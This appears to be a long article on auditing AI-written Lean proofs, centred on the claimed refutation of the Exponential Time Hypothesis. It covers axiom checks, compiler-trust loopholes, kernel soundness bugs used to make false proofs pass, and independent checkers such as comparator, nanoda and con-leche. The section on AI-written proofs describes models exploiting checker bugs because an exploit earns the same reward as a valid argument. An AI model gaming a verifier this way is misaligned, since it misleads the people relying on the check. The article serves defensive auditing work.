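The public Lean package *p_ne_np* uses added axioms in a claimed proof of a much more ambitious result, P ≠ NP. (This is not the project with the stored truth tables.) Its entry in the package index Reservoir describes the proof as machine-verified, with "0 sorries, 2 axioms". The main theorem states that any Boolean circuit that detects Hamiltonian cycles (closed routes that visit every vertex exactly once) in graphs with n vertices has size at least 2^(Ω(n)), which would imply P ≠ NP.

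The introductory file of the package's repository, *p-neq-np-lean*, describes both axioms as classical results with published proofs. One is a 1983 result by Aho, Ullman and Yannakakis, but the same file describes the other as a combination of two propositions from the project's own paper. Although the theorem's name ends in "unconditional", the kernel has checked only that the circuit bound follows if both axioms are true, and one of them is part of what the paper was meant to prove.

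The package's instructions are to search for lines that begin with "axiom" or "private axiom". That search finds both axioms here, but it would miss an indented one or one in a library. Running `#print axioms` on the main theorem lists every axiom its proof depends on, wherever the axiom is declared.

A clean axiom list can be misleading. In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), a record of the Lean community's discussions, Buzzard posted a "proof" of False, a statement from which anything can be proved. Lean reported that it depended on no axioms. Another contributor wrote that the most realistic danger they could think of was academic fraud, in which a scientist hides the trick inside an impressive automated proof procedure, and that an external checker would detect it.

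### Proofs that rely on compiled code

The axiom `Lean.trustCompiler` comes with Lean but is not one of the standard three. It allows a proof to use compiled code for a long calculation that would be slow in the kernel. Lean compiles the calculation into machine code and runs it, and the kernel accepts the answer. The proof then depends on the compiler and on any hand-optimized code that replaces a library function. If the compiled function ever gives a different answer from its mathematical definition, someone can use the difference to prove a false statement.

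Security researchers found such a difference in 2026. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in a function that extracts part of a string, not in the kernel itself. The function went wrong when extracting a single byte at an extremely large position, and the researchers used this to get Lean 4.33.1 to mark a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct.

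Lean's own automated procedures use compiled code in a few vetted places, and the Lean Language Reference describes these uses as generally trustworthy. But external checkers cannot check proofs that rely on compiled code, because they have no access to the compiler. For a result as important as a disproof of ETH, an auditor should want the axiom to be absent.

### Checking the proof with other programs

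lean4checker, a version of which comes with recent Lean releases as leanchecker, reads the compiled proofs and rechecks them with Lean's kernel. It rejects a theorem that skipped the kernel during the build. However, it uses the same kernel, and it assumes that the compiled files have a valid format. Malicious code could exploit that assumption.

A stricter tool, comparator, also checks which theorem the files prove. The auditor writes the intended statement in a separate file, the "challenge". Comparator builds the project in a sandbox, exports the proof as plain data, and rechecks the data outside the sandbox. It then confirms that the proven statement matches the challenge. Jason Rute had asked for this kind of tool in a Zulip Chat Archive (2025) thread. He would allow it to wrongly reject a few unusual proofs, but it should never accept an invalid one or overlook an extra axiom.

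OpenAI seems to have prepared for such checks, since the Lean file that Xena examined for Lech's conjecture is in a folder of its repository called "ComparatorChallenges". An auditor of the ETH proof could look there for a challenge file, but would need to read it closely before relying on it, because a challenge written by whoever wrote the proof is no more trustworthy than the original statement.

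None of these tools helps if the kernel has a bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted even though it was wrong. The disproof was written with AI assistance and contained no "sorry". The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1.

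In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, traces the error to the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. When the kernel translated these types into simpler ones, it dropped certain unused parameters before checking them. An invalid expression hidden in such a parameter could lead to a proof of False. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the expression, so a definition containing it had to go directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

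The disproof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the parameter, but a different bug made it accept the expression. Its developers had fixed that bug about a week earlier, and Kumar's project passed only the older version. An auditor therefore needs current versions of the checkers, even though the project should stay on its pinned version of Lean.

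The episode divided experts on the value of second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker found an error that a kernel had missed. He compares second checkers to a spare car, towed on a trailer, that breaks down along with the first. De Moura replies in effect that getting the disproof past both programs took two unrelated bugs. Paulson is right about the record up to July, but a second checker does add protection, since an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

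Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with correctness proofs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that, with Lean 4.35.0, the command `lake check --paranoid` rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. A proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from sets, which rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. The official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that the set theory is consistent. A fault in the compiler could still affect con-leche, so con-ron implements the same method in Rust. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

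### Why AI-written proofs need a stricter audit

A successful build and a normal axiom list are usually enough to accept a colleague's proof. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes "honest" proofs, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

A model can exploit a kernel bug without intending to deceive anyone. A mathematician who makes a mistake is very unlikely to write the exact expression that triggers such a bug, but a model that keeps trying until Lean accepts a proof may find it, because exploiting the bug earns the same reward as a valid argument. Models are also good at finding bugs. Ilunga's team was using GPT-5.6 for code review when it found the string error. Kumar also could not rule out that the model behind the Collatz disproof had seen the report of nanoda's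 bug.

The strict checks are so far a precaution. In *Riemann con leche*, an account of how con-leche came about, Joachim Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unprompted, only publicity stunts made to look that way. But the checks take little work compared with reading a long proof, and they may be the only detailed examination anyone gives to files that a model wrote in a day.

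### Who has checked the ETH files

On November 12, Buzzard wrote on Xena that nobody had yet run these tests systematically on OpenAI's October 6 collection, though he had no reason to expect failures. By then, OpenAI had retracted three of its papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code.

The ETH proof has received more attention, but much of that attention has gone to the formal statement, which Szeider and Totó Busnello read. Popular AI did not rebuild the files.

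Carlos Toledo's checks of November 6 were the most extensive, but he ran them on modified copies, so they are only indirect evidence that OpenAI's published files compile unchanged. The changes matter less for ETH itself, because any valid proof of a correct statement is enough. According to Novaknown, an AI reviewer approved the library work, and Toledo's records include the caveat that this "is not human approval".

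No public account appears to give the version of Lean that OpenAI used, the size of the files, the axioms behind the final theorem, or the kernels that accepted it. All of this should be easy to establish from the repository. The version is worth checking first, because releases from before the end of July contain the Collatz bug. Even a later formalization could have used one of these releases, since projects often stay on older versions.

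### The Riemann hypothesis proof as a comparison

A month later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a far larger AI-written proof, 17 million lines of Lean proving the Riemann hypothesis, the central conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities audited it and certified it as correct the following afternoon in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

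Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a running log of the checks, carried out with Anthropic's Claude Code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the first day. The five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so no Mathlib definition had been altered.

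The replay of every module through the official kernel finished at about 18:17. Nanoda accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. By about 21:55, lean4lean had accepted every module, though five exceeded its default step limit and had to be rerun with a higher limit.

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof, because they did not support one of its data types. Sutherland recorded this as "declined" and used a newer version of con-leche. Anyone auditing the ETH files may see similar messages, which do not mean that a proof is wrong.

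The library uses Lean 4.33.1, one of the releases with the string bug. The bug does not affect the five theorems, because the axiom list shows that none of them relies on compiled code.

Claude wrote much of con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, and helped Sutherland run the checks. This is less of a concern because Sutherland published the exported proof with a digital fingerprint of the file, so others can repeat the checks on the same data with programs that no AI wrote. Dozens of people compiled the library themselves and obtained the same export.

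| | Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI's ETH proof |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the formal statement | Mathlib, vetted by experts | OpenAI's own files, read by Szeider and Busnello |
| Outside builds | Dozens, with identical exports | Toledo's, from modified copies |
| Axioms | The three standard ones | No independent list published |
| Other kernels | Several, including nanoda and con-leche | None named |
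| Time after release | About one day | 11 days, for Toledo's checks |

The most important difference is in the first row. Mathlib already contained a short definition of the Riemann hypothesis, so the community could put it in a file that imported only Mathlib and use two tools to compare it with Alpöge's theorem. Mathlib has Turing machines but, as far as the published accounts show, no definition of ETH. To certify OpenAI's proof in the same way, someone would have to write a challenge file that defines formulas, their encoding and the machine's running time, and experts would have to agree on it. The same file could then be used for Anthropic's proof, with a proof connecting the two machine models where they differ.

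## What persuaded complexity theorists

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Lance Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that it was safe to assume ETH was "toast". Nobody had yet published an audit of the Lean files, and the experts OpenAI had asked to examine the proof had barely started. The Lean proof gave theorists a reason to believe the result before reading the argument. By then they also had other reasons, because Anthropic had released a second refutation on the day of the announcement, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted shorter proofs.

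### Raw research data

Between its October 6 collection and the ETH result, OpenAI changed how it released mathematics. The collection put hundreds of manuscripts online at once. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned it, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, imagined G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan, and noted that the group spoke only for its members. But Aaronson, himself a complexity theorist, also wanted researchers to press AI companies to behave better, and was glad that they increasingly did.

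OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for the three results of October 26 by organizing groups to understand them. It presented this new approach as a response to feedback from academics. The experts recommended three different release strategies. A group of physicists studied the quantum field theory paper, according to Quanta Magazine, and complexity theorists studied the ETH result.

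OpenAI's description of its manuscripts as "raw research data" is part of this plan. In experimental science, raw data are an instrument's readings before anyone has analyzed them. The comparison fits the text of the ETH proof. Novaknown, citing the journal Science, reports that the first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. For about a week of that time, OpenAI already had a Lean proof. The comparison doesn't fit the proof's logic, because a theorem already states its conclusion and a computer had checked this one more strictly than referees check most published papers.

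Calling a manuscript raw data also leaves the job of understanding it to academics, who in the case of ETH are doing it without pay.

### The review group

OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, who brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. Science reports that the three took no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement. Because OpenAI chose Williams, it matters that they are free to publish anything they find, including an error, and have no financial reason to play one down. Impagliazzo and Paturi also know part of the argument especially well, since the algorithm begins with a version of the Sparsification Lemma, which they proved with Francis Zane.

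Accounts of the group's purpose differ. Fortnow wrote that the three would "verify and study the proof", whereas OpenAI speaks of understanding the results. On October 26, the reviewers began by posting a disclaimer on their blog: "Our involvement should not be taken as certification of the claim." Without it, readers might have mistaken the involvement of three famous researchers for an endorsement before any of them had finished reading.

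By November 28, the group had not issued a report or set a date for one, according to Novaknown. It had proposed a virtual meeting before the end of 2026 and was asking other researchers what form it should take. A conference may follow, possibly in person in 2027.

The blog has been more useful as a place for other people's findings. Its page on replications of the Lean proofs included Totó Busnello's reading of the formal statements and Carlos Toledo's Lean checks. So the review's most concrete results in its first month came from volunteers and concerned the formal proof.

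Impagliazzo remained cautious in public, telling Science, "As far as I'm concerned, this is not 100% certain." The remark doesn't identify a suspected gap. It could mean that he doubted the formal statement, or only that he hadn't finished reading a long and difficult paper. His doubt may also have been slight, since someone who is 99% certain could say the same.

### Anthropic's refutation

The algorithm in Anthropic's paper has the same time bound as OpenAI's, 2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n))). Anthropic says its model found the algorithm on October 16, the day OpenAI's model found its own, "with 14M output tokens and no human input". That many tokens is equivalent to roughly ten million English words. The algorithm has no more practical use than OpenAI's. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, it becomes faster than exhaustive search only above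 10^10,000 variables.

Both Voss and Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, an article on the Russian science site N + 1, report that the two companies reached the result independently. A reader might doubt this because the dates and bounds match, Anthropic published second, and the October 16 date is Anthropic's own claim. The best evidence for independence is that Anthropic's algorithm uses a different recursion from the one in OpenAI's Appendix D. A model that had reworked OpenAI's paper in the hours after its release would probably have stayed closer to it.

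Even so, both models were presumably trained on the same decades of published work on satisfiability, and both companies were looking for famous open problems to solve. That may be enough to explain why two proofs of the same strength appeared at about the same time.

Anthropic's proof also has a Lean version, with a formal statement of its own:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent in the paper | n·log log n/√(log n) | n·log log n/√(log n) |
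| Exponent in Lean | n·(log log n)²/√(log n) | Same as in the paper |
| Who compared the Lean statement with the paper | No one named | AI models |
| Computing disclosed for the discovery | Apparently none | 14 million output tokens |
| Outside reviewers | Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams | None appointed |

Anthropic acknowledges in its paper that the Lean proof was "written by AI models and reviewed by other instances of the ...". In the file that introduces the Lean code, it also warns that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says." Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that readers could compare it with the paper themselves, but when it wrote the paper, it knew of no person who had done so.

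Novaknown reported this in a headline as copies of the same AI checking the proof. That is misleading about the logic, which Lean's kernel checks regardless of who wrote the files, but fair about the check that the formal statement matches the paper. One instance of a model is a poor judge of another's definitions because both could easily misread them in the same way.

The second refutation therefore helps most with mistakes in the formal statement, which the kernel cannot detect. Suppose, for illustration, that a statement written by a model has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a mistake that makes the theorem too easy. If such mistakes were independent, both companies' statements would be flawed in 1 of 400 cases. If a quarter of the mistakes came from misunderstandings that the two models share, the figure would be about 1 in 70. Two statements are much safer than one under either assumption,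 but a person who reads one of them carefully adds a kind of protection that a third model would not.

### The first month of reactions

Fortnow mentions the Lean proof in the first sentence of his October 28 post, then lists Anthropic's paper, the proofs by O'Donnell and Kintali, and the plans for a review. He writes "I have not verified the proof myself" just before calling the hypothesis toast. He doesn't say which item on the list convinced him, so the post isn't evidence that the Lean proof alone would have been enough.

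Fortnow's phrase "safe to assume" is practical advice. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis, and anyone writing another in late October had to decide whether to continue. Fortnow plainly thought they should not. He joked that a new book on computational hardness by his fellow blogger Bill Gasarch, with Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi, was "badly timed".

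Others quickly recognized the result's importance, whether or not they accepted it as proved. Holger Dell of the IT University of Copenhagen, who was not involved in the work, told Science that it was "clearly" a major breakthrough. Szeider, who judged OpenAI's Lean statement correct on October 27, still wrote "if the result holds". A correct statement and a successful check together prove the theorem, so his "if" allowed for a problem with the check. He knew about the check only from OpenAI's report.

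Press reports differed on whether to treat the refutation as established. On October 27, Самойлова reported that the models had refuted the hypothesis, while Popular AI wrote of what would follow "if the result survives review". Voss treated the refutation as a fact on November 1, but a headline six days later read *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*. By then Toledo had published his checks, so the evidence was better than when the more confident articles appeared. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams had made no announcement, and they had not promised to certify anything.

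O'Donnell and Kintali had understood enough of the argument to write simpler versions within two days, and on November 28 Cook reported the elementary refutation by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. Novaknown still wrote that day that no person had confirmed either company's proof. That may well be right, in the sense that nobody had publicly vouched for every line of the companies' papers, but it is weak evidence on whether ETH is false. Anyone who distrusts both companies can read one of the other proofs instead.

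The work researchers chose to do next is further evidence that they were persuaded. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues set about recovering the lower bounds that had depended on ETH, and Carmen Strassle and Bernardo Subercaseaux extended OpenAI's Appendix D to the simulation of nondeterministic machines. Few people would put that much work into the consequences of a theorem they expected to be wrong. This work also shows that people were already learning from the "raw data" before the review group met.

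### Formal proof before readable proof

Until recently, formalization came long after a result, if at all. Quanta Magazine gives the example of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott, now at France's National Center for Scientific Research, announced a proof in 2013. It had problems, which he believed he had fixed, but the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. A formal verification was finished only in November 2026.

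By then formalization had become much faster. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days in September, and on November 9 its researchers announced that they could now do it in 30 hours. Within about a week in early November, the startup Axiom Math announced four large formalizations, including those of the Weil conjectures and the Stacks Project, a huge open textbook of algebraic geometry. The most ambitious was of the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, said Axiom had "done impressive things", and other independent experts were also satisfied.

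In September Kevin Buzzard had predicted that researchers would begin to formalize modern research "on the fly". The disproof of ETH is an extreme case, because OpenAI had a Lean proof a day after the discovery but did not have a readable paper until a week later. Experts usually come to believe a proof by reading it, long before it is formalized, but here they began with a computer-checked result and could read the paper to find out why it was true.

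A referee normally checks each lemma for gaps, but a reader who trusts the Lean proof can skip the tedious estimates and look for the main idea, as O'Donnell and Kintali did when they gave up the best bound for a simpler argument. A mistake in the readable manuscript would also be less alarming now. It would need correcting, but the Lean proof would still support the refutation of ETH.

### What a checked proof leaves to people

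The argument for treating a machine-checked proof as settling correctness is that human checking is unreliable. In 2015 László Babai announced a much faster algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their vertices. Experts studied it for 14 months before Helfgott found a serious error in the analysis of the running time, which Babai repaired within about a week.

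Novaknown cites this episode as a reason for caution about ETH, but it is a better argument for formal proofs than against them. Babai had no formal proof, and a formal bound on the number of steps, like the one in OpenAI's Lean theorem, would have exposed the error.

Some theorists already rely on Lean in this way. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses an earlier OpenAI result on a problem he had worked on for years. Two players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once, and the problem is to determine how fast their chance of winning every copy falls as the number of copies grows. In 2016 Yuen proved that it falls at least polynomially, but left open whether it falls exponentially. He responded to OpenAI's proof of exponential decay by writing, "I presume the proof is correct (there's supposedly a Lean formalization, after all)".

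Yuen's "supposedly" reflects that he was relying on a report of a formalization and had not yet checked what it proved. Others insist that people must first confirm the theorem's statement. Popular AI raised this concern on October 27. A month later James McCallef argued in Novaknown that machines now check almost everything except whether the formal theorem is the one the companies claim. Toledo, who did far more work on the files than either, made the same point.

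Their argument is sound, and anyone who trusts Lean has to accept it, since Lean's kernel does not check the informal claim. But a reader can skip the proof and examine only the definitions and the statement of one theorem, which took Szeider no more than a day. This check also matters less for ETH than it did in October. If someone found a fatal mistake in OpenAI's formal statement, the company would lose its claim to a formal disproof, but the other proofs would still show that ETH is false.

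Aaronson makes the best case for human understanding. He expected no direct practical use for any result in the October 6 collection, but he had no doubt that if the right mathematicians understood the new ideas in those papers, they could do "all sorts of new things" with them, some of practical value. A Lean proof can't provide that understanding on its own. It establishes that a running time is possible, but a researcher who wants to adapt the method to another problem has to know which parts of the argument depend on satisfiability and which would work elsewhere.

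Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University went further, telling Scientific American that there was "no one who understands these papers and can tell whether they're correct or not". He works in mathematical physics, so he may have meant the quantum field theory paper rather than the one on ETH. His remark implies that someone must understand a proof to know that its theorem is true, which is hard to defend once a formal proof exists and people have read the statement it proves.

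It does not match how mathematicians behaved before AI either. They relied on the classification of finite simple groups for decades, although, as Quanta notes, no human had fully understood it. The obvious reply is that specialists had understood each part. When Axiom formalized the classification, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. The specialists had missed these errors but were still right about the theorem, presumably because they knew why each part worked and not only that each line followed from the last.

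Understanding the ETH proof is therefore worth pursuing, even though it is no longer needed to establish that the theorem is true. Yuen treats correctness and understanding separately. He presumed that the quantum result was correct and expected to need time to digest it. He was pleased that the proof began where his own paper had left off, and he could already see that it went further by using techniques probably familiar to specialists in operator theory. But he found OpenAI's document on the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

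Aaronson mentions one alternative, letting AI models do the understanding and applying as well. Mazor and Pass did not go that far. They used ChatGPT but describe the main ideas of their refutation as their own.
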